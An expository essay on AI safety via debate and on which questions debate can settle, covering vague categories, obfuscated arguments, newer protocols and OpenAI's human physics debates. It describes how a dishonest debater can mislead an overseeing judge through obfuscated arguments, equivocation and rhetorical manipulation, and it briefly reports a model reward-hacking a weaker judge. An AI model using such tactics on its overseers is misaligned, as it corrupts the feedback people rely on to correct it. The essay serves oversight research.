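# Which Questions AI Debate Can Settle: Vague Categories, Tied Answers and Choices of Value

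## How AI debate works and what it means to resolve a question

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue before a judge, usually a human, who decides which did better, and training then reinforces the winner's way of arguing. Irving, Christiano and Amodei described the method at the AI company OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers treat it as part of scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker supervisor can give accurate feedback to a stronger system.

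Training on human approval usually involves showing a person an output and asking whether it is good. This works only if the person can tell, and an unaided reader may miss a subtle flaw in a long proof or a large program. In debate, a second system, about as capable as the first, tries to find such flaws and show them to the judge.

### The game

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
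2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. What one debater wins the other loses, so each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as Irving and colleagues' example of picking the agent who said "the most useful true thing". Each debater chooses the answer it expects to be able to defend, rather than being assigned a side as in a school debating contest or a court. Both can choose the same answer.

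The running example in "AI safety via debate" is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge swings back to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice had instead switched from Alaska to Hawaii at her second turn, she ought to lose, because she had committed to Alaska and Bali was already a sufficient reply to it.

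Most of what bears on the choice, such as the beaches, the Alaskan summer and the month, never comes up. The possible points and counterpoints form a tree far too large to show anyone, and a debate follows one path through it. That path is informative only because both debaters made the strongest moves they had. Beth Barnes, who tested debate rules with human players at OpenAI, made the same point on the AI safety podcast AXRP in 2021, when she said that a single transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if we assume the loser raised every relevant criticism. Debate is therefore mainly a source of training signal. Once the system is trained, it can state its answer and stop after step 2.

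Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They hope that, if this claim holds, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium of the game, where an equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither debater gains by changing strategy alone. They treat the claim as an empirical one that might hold for some subjects and judges but not others.

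"AI Safety via Debate" supports its proposal with a small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of an image. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these games the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it didn't have to, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%, so a good part of the advantage of honesty came from making the liar commit to one digit. Every image had a true digit, so the experiment did not test debate on questions that have no correct answer.

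The theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that returns true or false and runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input). Alone, *H* can answer only the questions it can compute, the class P. If one agent may supply evidence *x* about a question *q* for *H* to check, the questions have the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) is true", which gives the class NP. An opponent who may answer with any *y* adds "for all *y*", and each further turn adds another such clause. With polynomially many turns, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers generally believe this class is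 much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy and note that it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no errors. Another assumption matters more to what debate can settle: *H* computes a fixed true or false for each input, so no input is a borderline case or has two readings.

### When a debate resolves a question

A debate resolves a question when every answer the debaters give at equilibrium is correct. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) formalizes this idea using a set of possible worlds, a probability distribution over them, and a function τ (tau) that gives the distance, zero or greater, between an answer to a question and the truth in a given world. For many questions, τ can be 0 for correct answers and 1 for all others. For "Which restaurant should I go to?", it could measure how dissatisfied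 the asker would be at each restaurant.

The debaters know which world is the actual one, but the judge does not. They choose their answers at the same time and then argue. The judge can make one easy check, such as comparing two menus, before assigning payoffs. The outcome is the answer of the debater with the higher payoff, or of one chosen by coin toss if the payoffs are equal. The τ of that outcome is the debate's error. Kovařík and Carey call a debate ε-truth-promoting if the error never exceeds ε in any possible world, at any equilibrium, and truth-promoting if ε is zero. This standard is demanding because a debate fails it if even one equilibrium in one unlikely world has an error above ε.

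A toy case from the same paper illustrates the definition. The world is a long row of zeros and ones, and the question is whether the number of ones among the first *K* entries is odd. The answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no, but debaters may also give any number in between. They can argue only by revealing entries, and each may reveal *N* of them. The judge initially considers each entry equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the judge's belief stays at exactly one half until all *K* entries have been revealed. Payoffs depend on how close each debater's answer is to the judge's final belief. If *K* is at most *N*, either debater can reveal all *K* entries alone, so the best answer for both is the true one. If *K* is *N* + 1, either can keep the judge at one half by revealing only irrelevant entries, so the best answer for both is one half. The true answer is 0 or 1, so the error is one half and the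 debate is not truth-promoting, even though the question is completely definite.

All of this assumes that τ exists. Kovařík and Carey include it in the debate environment, among the things a designer generally cannot change, and then take it as given. If a question has no such measure, the definition does not apply, so it does not class the debate as a failure. The assumption is common in the field. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) says that work on scalable oversight assumes people's true preferences are encoded by a function that is hard for them to compute and easy for an AI. This is hardly controversial for arithmetic, but it is a substantial philosophical commitment for the choice between two immigration policies.

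Because nobody can compare a debate directly with the truth, one way around the problem is to compare it with a procedure. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did this in a 2025 sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use. The sketch describes a computation, *M*, far too large to run, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument and put each line of debate before simulated human judges. A good debate protocol should give the same answers as *M* with far less computation. *M*'s answers are a clearer target than truth in the abstract, and in principle they could be defined even where τ seems doubtful. But the safety case also depends on the premise that *M*'s answers are true for most tasks, so it still needs a standard of correctness.

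### Five kinds of question

It helps to separate questions into five kinds by what happens to τ, because debate may work well on one kind and not help at all with another.

Some questions are hard to answer but have a definite answer, such as how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number *x*. Irving and colleagues show how a debate could settle this question before a judge who can do little more than add, subtract and test one number for primality. Alice states the count up to *x* and the count up to *x*/2, which commits her to a figure for each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way and Bob picks again, until the disputed range contains a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice's first figure was right, Bob has no winning reply. Here τ exists and is zero for exactly one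 answer, and the only difficulty is computing that answer.

Other questions are vague, such as whether a colour halfway between red and orange counts as red. English speakers have never agreed on an exact boundary between the two, so a better measurement of the light would not help. No further fact makes "yes" correct or incorrect, so nothing determines whether that answer's distance from the truth is 0 or 1.

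An underspecified question leaves out something its answer depends on. The 2018 paper uses "What is the best article about cats?" as an example of a question with too much background material for a judge to read, but the question is also underspecified, because a vet and a seven-year-old need different articles. Unlike the vague question, which had no measure, this one has a separate measure for each reader and purpose. The asker can usually pick one by saying what the article is for.

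Other questions have several equally good answers. A debater asked for a prime between 20 and 30 may say 23 or 29. The distance measure is well defined here and is zero for both answers. Kovařík and Carey's definition allows for this, since it requires only that the outcome have distance zero, and several outcomes can meet that requirement.

The answer to a value question depends on how the outcomes are weighed, even when everyone agrees on what the outcomes would be. Two people might accept the same forecasts for wages, rents and the migrants' own gains, and still disagree about which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial, because only one of them counts the migrants' gains in full. Each weighting yields its own τ. As with the cat article, the question leaves something unspecified, but here the asker may be unable to supply it by explaining what they meant, because they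 wanted help choosing the weighting. Kovařík and Carey use the immigration question as an example alongside algebra and the board game Go. They worry that a compelling lie might defeat "the correct answer" to it, and so assume that it has one.

Real questions mix these kinds. The exchange in the vacation example depends on how long it takes to get a passport, which is a matter of fact. But when Barnes broke the same question into parts for Filan, she listed the climates the traveller likes alongside the price of flights and the state of the passport. A debate could establish every fact about Bali and still leave open the choice between warm beaches and cold mountains.

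### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can also fail on questions with definite answers. The best-known failure of this kind is the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can locate the flaw, even though both may know there is one. This failure is easy to confuse with the problems that vague terms cause.

A debater can build such an argument with simple logic. Suppose Alice wants to support a false claim *P*. She picks an unrelated statement *B* that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then offers two premises: *Q*, which is "if *B*, then *P*", and "if *Q*, then *P*". Together they imply *P*. Since *P* is false, exactly one of the premises is false, and which one depends on *B*, so neither debater knows. Alice can then support each premise in the same way, using a new uncertain statement in place of *B*. A true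 premise is always replaced by two true ones, and the false premise by one true and one false, so the number of premises doubles each round while only one is false. After twenty rounds there are about a million premises. Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong, but any premise he challenges will almost certainly be true.

Banning arguments that look like this would not be enough, because honest arguments can be long too, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that they contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes gave Filan the example of RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has found. A dishonest debater might insist that it has no factors, since the opponent cannot name any. The honest debater can reply with a test that shows the number is composite, and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater then says that the proof contains an error but cannot say where. Barnes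 granted that this proof is short enough to make that objection look weak. She was more worried about subjects such as quantum physics, where a lay judge has no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

It is uncertain how often this would happen in practice. Barnes and her colleagues asked people who knew physics to debate physics problems before judges who knew little, and found that the debaters could write obfuscated arguments for wrong answers. But Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown in experiments that the strategy works. Later theoretical papers treat the danger as more or less established, which is perhaps more than that evidence supports, though guarding against it seems sensible.

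An obfuscated argument contains a false step that a debater with enough computing power would find. More computing power would not help with a vague case, such as the colour between red and orange, because it involves no mistake.

### Where the research stands

Much of the recent theory addresses obfuscation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the flaw. In earlier protocols of this kind, Alice broke her claim into subclaims and Bob had to say which was wrong. In prover-estimator debate, Bob, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each subclaim. Alice, the prover, must then pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that she cannot find it herself, Bob can assign fairly low probabilities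 to all the subclaims, and she has no particular one to object to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using comparable computing effort.

The protocol requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not have large effects on the conclusion. An honest prover who has a stable argument can win, but if every workable argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

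*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems in a simpler way. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half the papers support it, so she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick at random from the two thirds she listed and has at least a one in four chance of catching an error (one sixth divided by two thirds). If she instead claims a bare majority of 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob may have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas in prover-estimator debate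 it holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can only consult human judgement and not exploit any further structure in it.

They describe their sensitivity rule as natural for claims that involve "fuzzy human judgments", which could mislead a reader interested in vague questions. In both papers, every question has a yes-or-no answer, and human judgement is a function that returns one bit. The protocols can handle imprecise steps on the way to a definite answer, but they can't represent a question that has no definite answer.

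UK AISI's safety case excludes value judgements, and it lists requirements that are still unmet even for definite questions. Training has to reach the equilibrium, which it may not do if a system deliberately avoids high-reward strategies. The human judgements at the bottom of each debate also have to be free of large systematic errors. This second requirement affects how much experiments can show, because most recent ones use a weaker AI model in place of the human judge, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference stated in its title.

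The most encouraging training result so far comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, while training on the true answers gave 77.3%. The critic needed a strict word limit, because in preliminary runs without one it won almost every debate by writing at length, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that most need a method like debate, but they tested it only on competition-style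 problems with reference answers.

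## Categories without a settled boundary

People almost never disagree about whether an animal is a cat or a dog, which makes the pair a convenient test for debate. Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. The researchers recommend assigning sides at random, because debaters who choose their own might both tell the truth. The debaters argue in ordinary language and can draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal only one pixel of the photograph, which they cannot fake. The judge then decides who is telling the truth.

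One pixel is enough because the debaters use it mostly as a threat. Alice can say that a pixel is green. If Bob knows that this is false, he can reveal the pixel and win, so by leaving it hidden he concedes the point. A lie must also fit the rest of the picture. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, cannot admit this, so he says that the photograph shows a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They go on until they disagree about a pixel that Bob cannot explain away, and Alice reveals it.

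Irving and colleagues built a website for the game and played it informally. They report that lying is extremely difficult once the players know how to play, and that the honest player usually wins. They ran no formal experiment, so this is only the impression of a few researchers playing their own game. It is believable, though, because a liar eventually has to describe a pixel wrongly, while a true description fits every pixel.

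### An animal that fits both words

Stuart Armstrong, who has written a good deal about AI safety, used the same game with a different animal, one that is genetically a cat but looks and, he stipulates, behaves like a dog. Alice argues that it is a cat and can cite its genes, while Bob argues that it is a dog and can cite its muzzle and barking. Revealing more pixels will not help, because both already accept what the pixels show.

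Armstrong admits that the example is contrived, but he thinks the same thing happens with many questions that matter more, including what would count as a good outcome from advanced AI.

1. A definition by genes and a definition by looks and behaviour both fit the ordinary use of "cat" and "dog".
2. The debaters agree on every fact.
3. A debater's reward depends only on which label the judge accepts.
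4. So each debater gains by getting its own definition accepted, and if manipulating the judge's intuitions is the best way to do that, it gains by manipulation.

The conclusion does follow, more or less. Whether it should worry anyone depends on how often the premises are true together.

### What the judge already means by the word

Ordinary usage may not leave both definitions open for this animal. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that words for natural kinds refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar examples. A metal that looks like gold but has a different atomic structure is not gold, even if everyone has been calling it gold. On this view, an animal with a cat's genes is a cat, however strange, and Alice should win on the merits. Armstrong's description somewhat supports her, since he introduces the creature as actually a cat, in the genetic sense.

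Other writers doubt that the names of animals work like this. A letter in the journal Inference describes such names as older than evolutionary theory and based on structure or function, much like "chair" or "window". Its example is "fish". Biologists like to name clades, groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants, and some of them now use "fish" for the clade of all vertebrates with jaws, which includes whales and people. A biologist who calls a whale a fish in this sense is proposing a change to ordinary language that most listeners have never heard of. The example also shows that "go by descent" is less definite than it sounds, because a strict rule about ancestry would class whales as fish again after comparative anatomists had stopped doing so.

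The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* argues, more radically, that whales were fish for as long as ordinary people firmly believed they were. It says that people then changed their minds for bad reasons, but that whales are no longer fish now that almost every educated person is confident they are not. If correctness follows usage in this way, Alice and Bob may disagree about a fact after all, namely how people use the word, and they can bring evidence about it. The view is also awkward for debate, because a system that talked enough people into a new usage would make its own answer correct.

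Usage gives little guidance about things nobody has met before. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this the open texture of words, and one of his examples was a cat that grows gigantic. Speakers have never had to decide whether such a thing would still be a cat, so past usage does not settle the question. Real animals can come close to such cases. The brown bears of three islands in south-east Alaska look and live like other brown bears and have mostly brown bear genes, but their mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring, is closer to that of polar bears.

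Whether Armstrong's case has a settled answer depends on the judge. A judge who defers to geneticists already has a definition under which the animal is a cat, so the case is an ordinary question with a slightly surprising answer. A judge who uses "dog" for anything that barks has a definition under which it is a dog. The argument works only if the judge has no fixed habit either way. Such judges are probably rare for "cat" and common for "intelligent", "fair" or "harmful".

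### Whether honesty can still win

The premise about reward fits the one-pixel game better than debate in general. In the game, someone assigns the sides and there are only two labels. In training, the debaters choose their answers, and the basic rules allow Alice to answer "a cat by its genes, with the looks and habits of a dog". Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward the most useful true statement, and Alice's answer is hard to beat because Bob's answer, "dog", is less informative and at most equally true.

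They also suggest telling judges to punish misleading play that the other debater has exposed, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. That would help against a debater who moves from "looks like a dog" to "is a dog" without acknowledging the step. It helps less when both debaters do this. Alice's move from "has a cat's genes" to "is a cat" also relies on a definition she has not defended, and a judge looking for a false statement may not find one from either side.

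If debaters can choose their answers freely and "cat" is slightly easier to defend to the judge than "dog", both will learn to say "cat", and no one will see a dispute over definitions. For a truly borderline animal, Kovařík and Carey's measure of error may not apply to either label. Training would then lead the debaters to whichever definition the judge accepts most readily, and their agreement would look like evidence that the answer was right.

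An honest debater might instead try to win by showing that the dispute is only about a word. A familiar test is to stop using the word and see whether anything is left to argue about. In the animal example, nothing is left, because both debaters accept the facts about its genes, muzzle and barking. But often something does remain. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* applies the test to a real debate between two computer scientists that depended partly on the meaning of "intelligent". In one sense of the word, a dog or horse that forms a natural resonance with a person is intelligent, although it does little to steer the future. In the same sense, it might be reasonable not to call a machine intelligent even if it had overwhelming power to turn matter into paperclips. According to the essay, two real phenomena remain without the word, and each speaker had been referring to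 one of them. An audience that learns this can ask about each phenomenon separately.

A debater who makes this move is being honest but will not always win. A judge who asked "cat or dog?" may think the debater is dodging, and Bob can insist the question was perfectly clear. Armstrong expects the debate to shift to whether the question is ambiguous.

Irving and colleagues point out that the people running a debate can also ask the judge's opinion after different statements, and that the method is not working if each new statement still changes that opinion at the end. A judge who says "cat" after hearing about the genes, "dog" after hearing about the barking and "cat" again at the next mention of genes is probably switching definitions. This check takes little effort, but it cannot distinguish a vague question from a factual debate that stopped too early. It also misses cases where both debaters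 have already settled on the easier label.

The temptation to manipulate may be no greater on questions about vague categories than on questions of fact, because the reward is the same. A debater arguing about the number of primes below a million also wins only if the judge believes it, so it too would use flattery or confusion if they worked. Irving and colleagues worry about manipulation on factual questions because people tend to rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, a habit psychologists call belief bias.

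When a debater lies about the primes, the opponent can point to a false number. Neither label is false in Armstrong's case, so the debaters have no lie to expose, and a small advantage in rhetoric can decide the result. Armstrong is right about this, although "manipulation" is perhaps too strong a word for some of this rhetoric, since an advocate who stresses the genes to a judge who knows all about the barking has not deceived anyone.

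Remedies for factual error also work differently here. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges and giving more weight to better judges. A majority vote on the animal would mostly show which definition is more popular. If correctness follows usage, that is the right thing to find out, but there is no obvious way to identify the better judges.

### Borderline cases and the sorites argument

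The argument so far has assumed that some cases really are borderline. Philosophers have long disagreed about what that means, and an honest debater would say different things about such a case under different theories.

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, things to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Tall", "old" and "heap" are the usual examples, and each depends mainly on one scale. Armstrong's animal, by contrast, is borderline because it has only some of several features that normally go together, and nobody has ever said which of them matter most. Some philosophers call this combinatory vagueness. It raises the same problems as vagueness along one scale, and also the problem of how to weigh the features.

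The standard puzzle is the sorites argument, named after the Greek word for heap. One grain of sand is not a heap. Adding one grain never turns something that is not a heap into a heap. Therefore a million grains are not a heap. Both premises look true, each step is valid, and the conclusion is false.

Cats and dogs provide a real example. They share an ancestor that lived tens of millions of years ago. A line of animals runs from a living cat back through her mother, grandmother and so on to that ancestor, then forward through its other descendants to a living dog. Each animal in the line is the parent or child of the next. If one animal in the line is a cat, then surely the next is too. Repeating this step from the living cat onward leads to the conclusion that the dog is a cat.

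In the prime-counting debate, repeated halving exposes Alice's error. The same method works against Bob when Alice defends the sorites argument that a dog is a cat and demands that he say where it goes wrong. She asks whether the animal in the middle of the line is a cat. If he says yes, the change must come later, and if he says no, it must come earlier. With fifty million animals in the line, about 26 such questions force him to say that one animal is a cat and its neighbour is not. The judge sees no relevant difference between a mother and her offspring, so Bob looks foolish even though he was right that a dog is not a cat.

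Most judges would refuse to believe that a dog is a cat, so Alice would lose anyway. She would do much better to stop her argument halfway along the line, where the judge has no firm opinion.

### Three accounts of vagueness

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. Somewhere in the line there is a last cat, so the premise about neighbours is false, but only at one point. Williamson argues that we cannot know where the boundary is because a very slight difference in how people used the word would have moved it by one animal without anyone noticing. Anyone who named the right animal would therefore be right by luck, which is not knowledge. Critics doubt that the loose habits of millions of speakers could fix so exact a boundary. Epistemicists reply that usage does fix it, in a way too complicated for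 anyone to trace.

On this account, the sorites argument is much like an obfuscated argument, except that more computing power would not reveal the false step. If Armstrong's animal is borderline, an honest debater should say that "it is a cat" is either true or false, and that nobody can know which. Each label would have the distance from the truth that Kovařík and Carey need, but neither the debaters nor the judge could ever learn it, so training could reward the true label only by accident.

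Supervaluationists deny that there is a hidden boundary. They hold that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, called sharpenings, which agree on the clear cases and differ on the borderline ones. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. Kit Fine gave the theory its best-known form. If one acceptable sharpening classifies animals by genes and another by looks and behaviour, "it is a cat" is true on one and false on the other, so it is neither true nor false. The same holds for "it is a dog".

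Yet "it is either a cat or a dog" is true, because each sharpening makes one half true. "It is both" is false, because the two words have to be sharpened together and no acceptable sharpening lets them overlap. An honest debater can therefore assert that the animal is one or the other while declining to say which. A judge would need some training to reward this answer, because it sounds evasive. The theory has the same odd result for the line of ancestors. "There is a last cat" is true on every sharpening, although no animal is the last cat on all of them.

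A stubborn debater can also reopen the dispute by contesting which sharpenings are acceptable. Alice may claim that a definition of "cat" by looks is not an acceptable sharpening, since no vet would use it. Supervaluationists need some account of which sharpenings are acceptable, and "acceptable" appears to have borderline cases too.

Degree theorists allow a sentence to be true to a degree between 0 and 1. In a shorter line of 1,001 animals, numbered from 0 (the cat) to 1,000 (the dog), the truth of "animal *n* is a cat" might fall evenly from 1 to 0, so that its value is 1 − *n*/1000. In one common system, if the second part of an "if … then" sentence is less true than the first, the value of the whole sentence is 1 minus the difference. Each sentence of the form "if animal *n* is a cat, so is animal *n* + 1" then has the value 0.999. Each step is convincing because it is almost perfectly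 true, but the small losses add up over a thousand steps, and "animal 1,000 is a cat" has the value 0.

An honest debater might then say that Armstrong's animal is a cat to degree 0.6. One objection is that nothing seems to make 0.6 correct and 0.59 wrong. The problem is worse for this animal because any figure depends on how much weight genes get relative to looks, which is what Alice and Bob disagree about. Another objection is that the usual rule gives "*A* and *B*" the lower of the two values, so "it is a cat and it is not a cat" comes out 0.4 true, when most people would call it simply false.

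A degree of truth is easy to confuse with a probability. In Kovařík and Carey's bit-counting game, the judge answers one half only because of what they have not yet seen. When a degree theorist assigns 0.6 to a claim about the animal, the number describes the animal, and more evidence would not change it. A judge who mistakes that number for a confidence level will think that more investigation could settle the question.

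On all three accounts, a debater who flatly calls a borderline animal a cat claims too much and should instead report its genes, appearance and behaviour. The accounts differ more in how they classify the failure when a debate returns only the label. An epistemicist would call the label a guess that may be correct, a supervaluationist would call it not true, and a degree theorist would call it partly true. Anyone who wants to score a debate system on borderline questions has to choose one of these accounts or leave such questions out.

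### Categories drawn for a purpose

These theories don't address why anyone wants the animal classified. Scott Alexander starts from that question in an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019). He is responding to people who argue that the Bible is fallible because Jonah's "big fish" was a whale, and whales are not fish. Alexander first replies that the passage may refer to an actual fish. His main reply is that the ancient Hebrews were free to call whales fish. Even if they had sequenced the genome of every known sea creature, he argues, there would still be "nothing whatsoever wrong, false, or incorrect" in calling a whale a fish.

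Alexander argues that where to draw a category's boundary depends on what the category is for. He imagines King Solomon running one ministry for sea creatures and another for land beasts. Whales belong with the first because its officials have boats, and a ministry of mammals would serve the king badly. Modern biologists sort animals for other purposes and group whales with mammals, but neither they nor Solomon are mistaken about whales.

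This makes the dispute over Armstrong's animal look much less hopeless. Permethrin, which is common in flea products for dogs, can kill cats, presumably because of their inherited chemistry and not the shape of their muzzles, so a vet choosing a flea treatment should call the animal a cat. A landlord who bans dogs because of the noise should treat it as a dog. Stating the purpose in effect replaces the label with a more exact question, so Alice and Bob can argue about poisons or barking, and either can catch the other in a falsehood.

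Even without a settled boundary, some categories are better than others. *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* accepts that dolphins and fish have obvious similarities, but maintains that categories can be more or less wrong. It says clear examples of bad categories are rare because human minds evolved in an orderly world, so inventing a really bad one takes some ingenuity. *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* considers the objection that people who aren't biologists have no reason to prefer ancestry to features that matter to them. One answer is that ancestry predicts more. Someone who learns that dolphins are mammals can infer that they breathe air, have warm blood and nurse their young, which is much more than they could infer from knowing only that dolphins swim and have fins.

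This disagreement is about how much categories should depend on purposes, and Alexander could accept most of the reply, since prediction is a purpose too. The reply gives debaters something useful to argue about, because whether a grouping supports reliable predictions is a question of fact. But a category that predicts more in general may still be the wrong one for the person asking, such as someone at the sea ministry, which gains little from knowing that whales produce milk.

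Courts have had to settle such disputes. *Cutting the World at Its Joints* (Najafi and Burnett, 2007) discusses Maurice v. Judd, an 1818 New York case over whether a whale was legally a fish. Comparative anatomists had by then begun to classify animals by their internal organs. An oil merchant had refused to pay the inspection fee that state law imposed on fish oil, arguing that his was whale oil. The jury sided with the inspector. Much of the argument concerned the nature of whales, although the law existed to regulate the sale of oil. Evidence about leaking casks and adulterated oil could have helped to answer whether buyers of whale oil needed an inspector's protection, and the whale's anatomy had very little to do with that question.

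## Meanings that shift during a debate

A debate can go wrong over the meaning of a word even when the question has a definite answer. Suppose someone asks whether a flea product containing permethrin is safe for Armstrong's animal, the genetic cat that looks and barks like a dog. Bob argues that the animal is a dog and the product is safe for dogs, so it is safe for this animal. No single sense of "dog" makes both premises true. The first is true if the word covers anything that looks and barks like a dog, but the second is true if it means an animal with a dog's body chemistry.

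Bob is equivocating, which means using one expression in two senses within a single argument. Unlike vagueness, which belongs to a word or a question, equivocation is a fault in the argument itself. When Alice and Bob argued about whether to call the animal a cat or a dog, each could have kept to one definition throughout and they would still have disagreed. But the flea question has a definite answer, because the product either will or won't poison the animal, and Bob can get it wrong only by switching senses.

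### The physics debates

In the second half of 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving ran debates at OpenAI in which people played the parts of the AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, explains the idea with a physicist who is paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson. Such a physicist has little reason to be careful, or even correct. Rules that get honest answers from the physicist might also get them from a machine that knows more physics than its supervisors.

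The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say what happens to the water level when the ice melts. One debater defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

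In the earliest debates, the players took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing and judges who had read a single explanation, right or wrong. The workers rushed, so the data were poor. But the debates were also unreliable with very smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The team then replaced the statistical comparison with the 90% target, which was quicker to measure and more demanding, since a small gain over a baseline would not show that honesty has a systematic advantage.

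Debating in free text made it easy for players to avoid the point. In one debate, the honest player asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied within the iceberg. To avoid answering, the other player asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections a player had answered. Dishonest players also did well when they got the judge to accept their breakdown of the problem early, because they could then make a series of true claims that led to a false conclusion.

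The team's remedy was a stricter format. In each round, both players support their positions with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters in all, and then object to each other's claims. A player may concede an objection or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round, and this continues until the judge has only a narrow claim to decide. As in the prime-counting debate, repeated narrowing should eventually leave the liar no way to evade. The format did make evasion harder, but it also made equivocation easier, because narrowing removes each claim from its context and 250 characters is rarely enough to explain an unfamiliar concept exactly.

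### How the trick works

Suppose a dishonest debater argues for a false claim *Y* from two premises, *X* and "if *X*, then *Y*". *X* has one reading that is true but does not imply *Y*, and another that implies *Y* but is false. The dishonest debater defends the true reading when the honest debater challenges *X*, and switches to the false one when the honest debater challenges the step from *X* to *Y*. In ordinary arguments, people often call this the motte-and-bailey fallacy.

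It came up in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side. Here *X* is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and *Y* is "the water spills over".

A made-up example shows the error. Suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms and has a 10-litre bubble below the waterline, and ignore the weight of the air. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so 90 litres of the iceberg are below the waterline, 80 of ice and 10 of air. When the air leaks out and water replaces it, the ice sinks until 90 litres of ice are below the waterline. The displacement of the ice alone has risen from 80 litres to 90, but the displacement of the whole iceberg is still 90 litres, so the water level has not changed.

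If the honest debater denies that the displacement increased, the opponent says that "the iceberg" means the ice, which did go from 80 litres to 90. If the honest debater denies that water would spill, the opponent says that "the iceberg" means the whole object, and a larger total displacement would certainly raise the water. Each defence sounds right alone, and the judge mostly sees only the one given in response to the honest debater's chosen attack.

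The honest debater can try to explain that the opponent's meaning has changed since an earlier round. This takes up much of the character limit and requires the judge to compare two rounds on an unfamiliar subject. Barnes and colleagues found that it did not work reliably, and they expected more trouble with concepts harder than volume and displacement. Declaring that anyone who speaks ambiguously loses would not help, because honest debaters inevitably say ambiguous things too. When a phrase has only two readings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent means. The problem is serious when a phrase has more possible readings than the debaters have room to rule out, because the opponent then always has at least two left.

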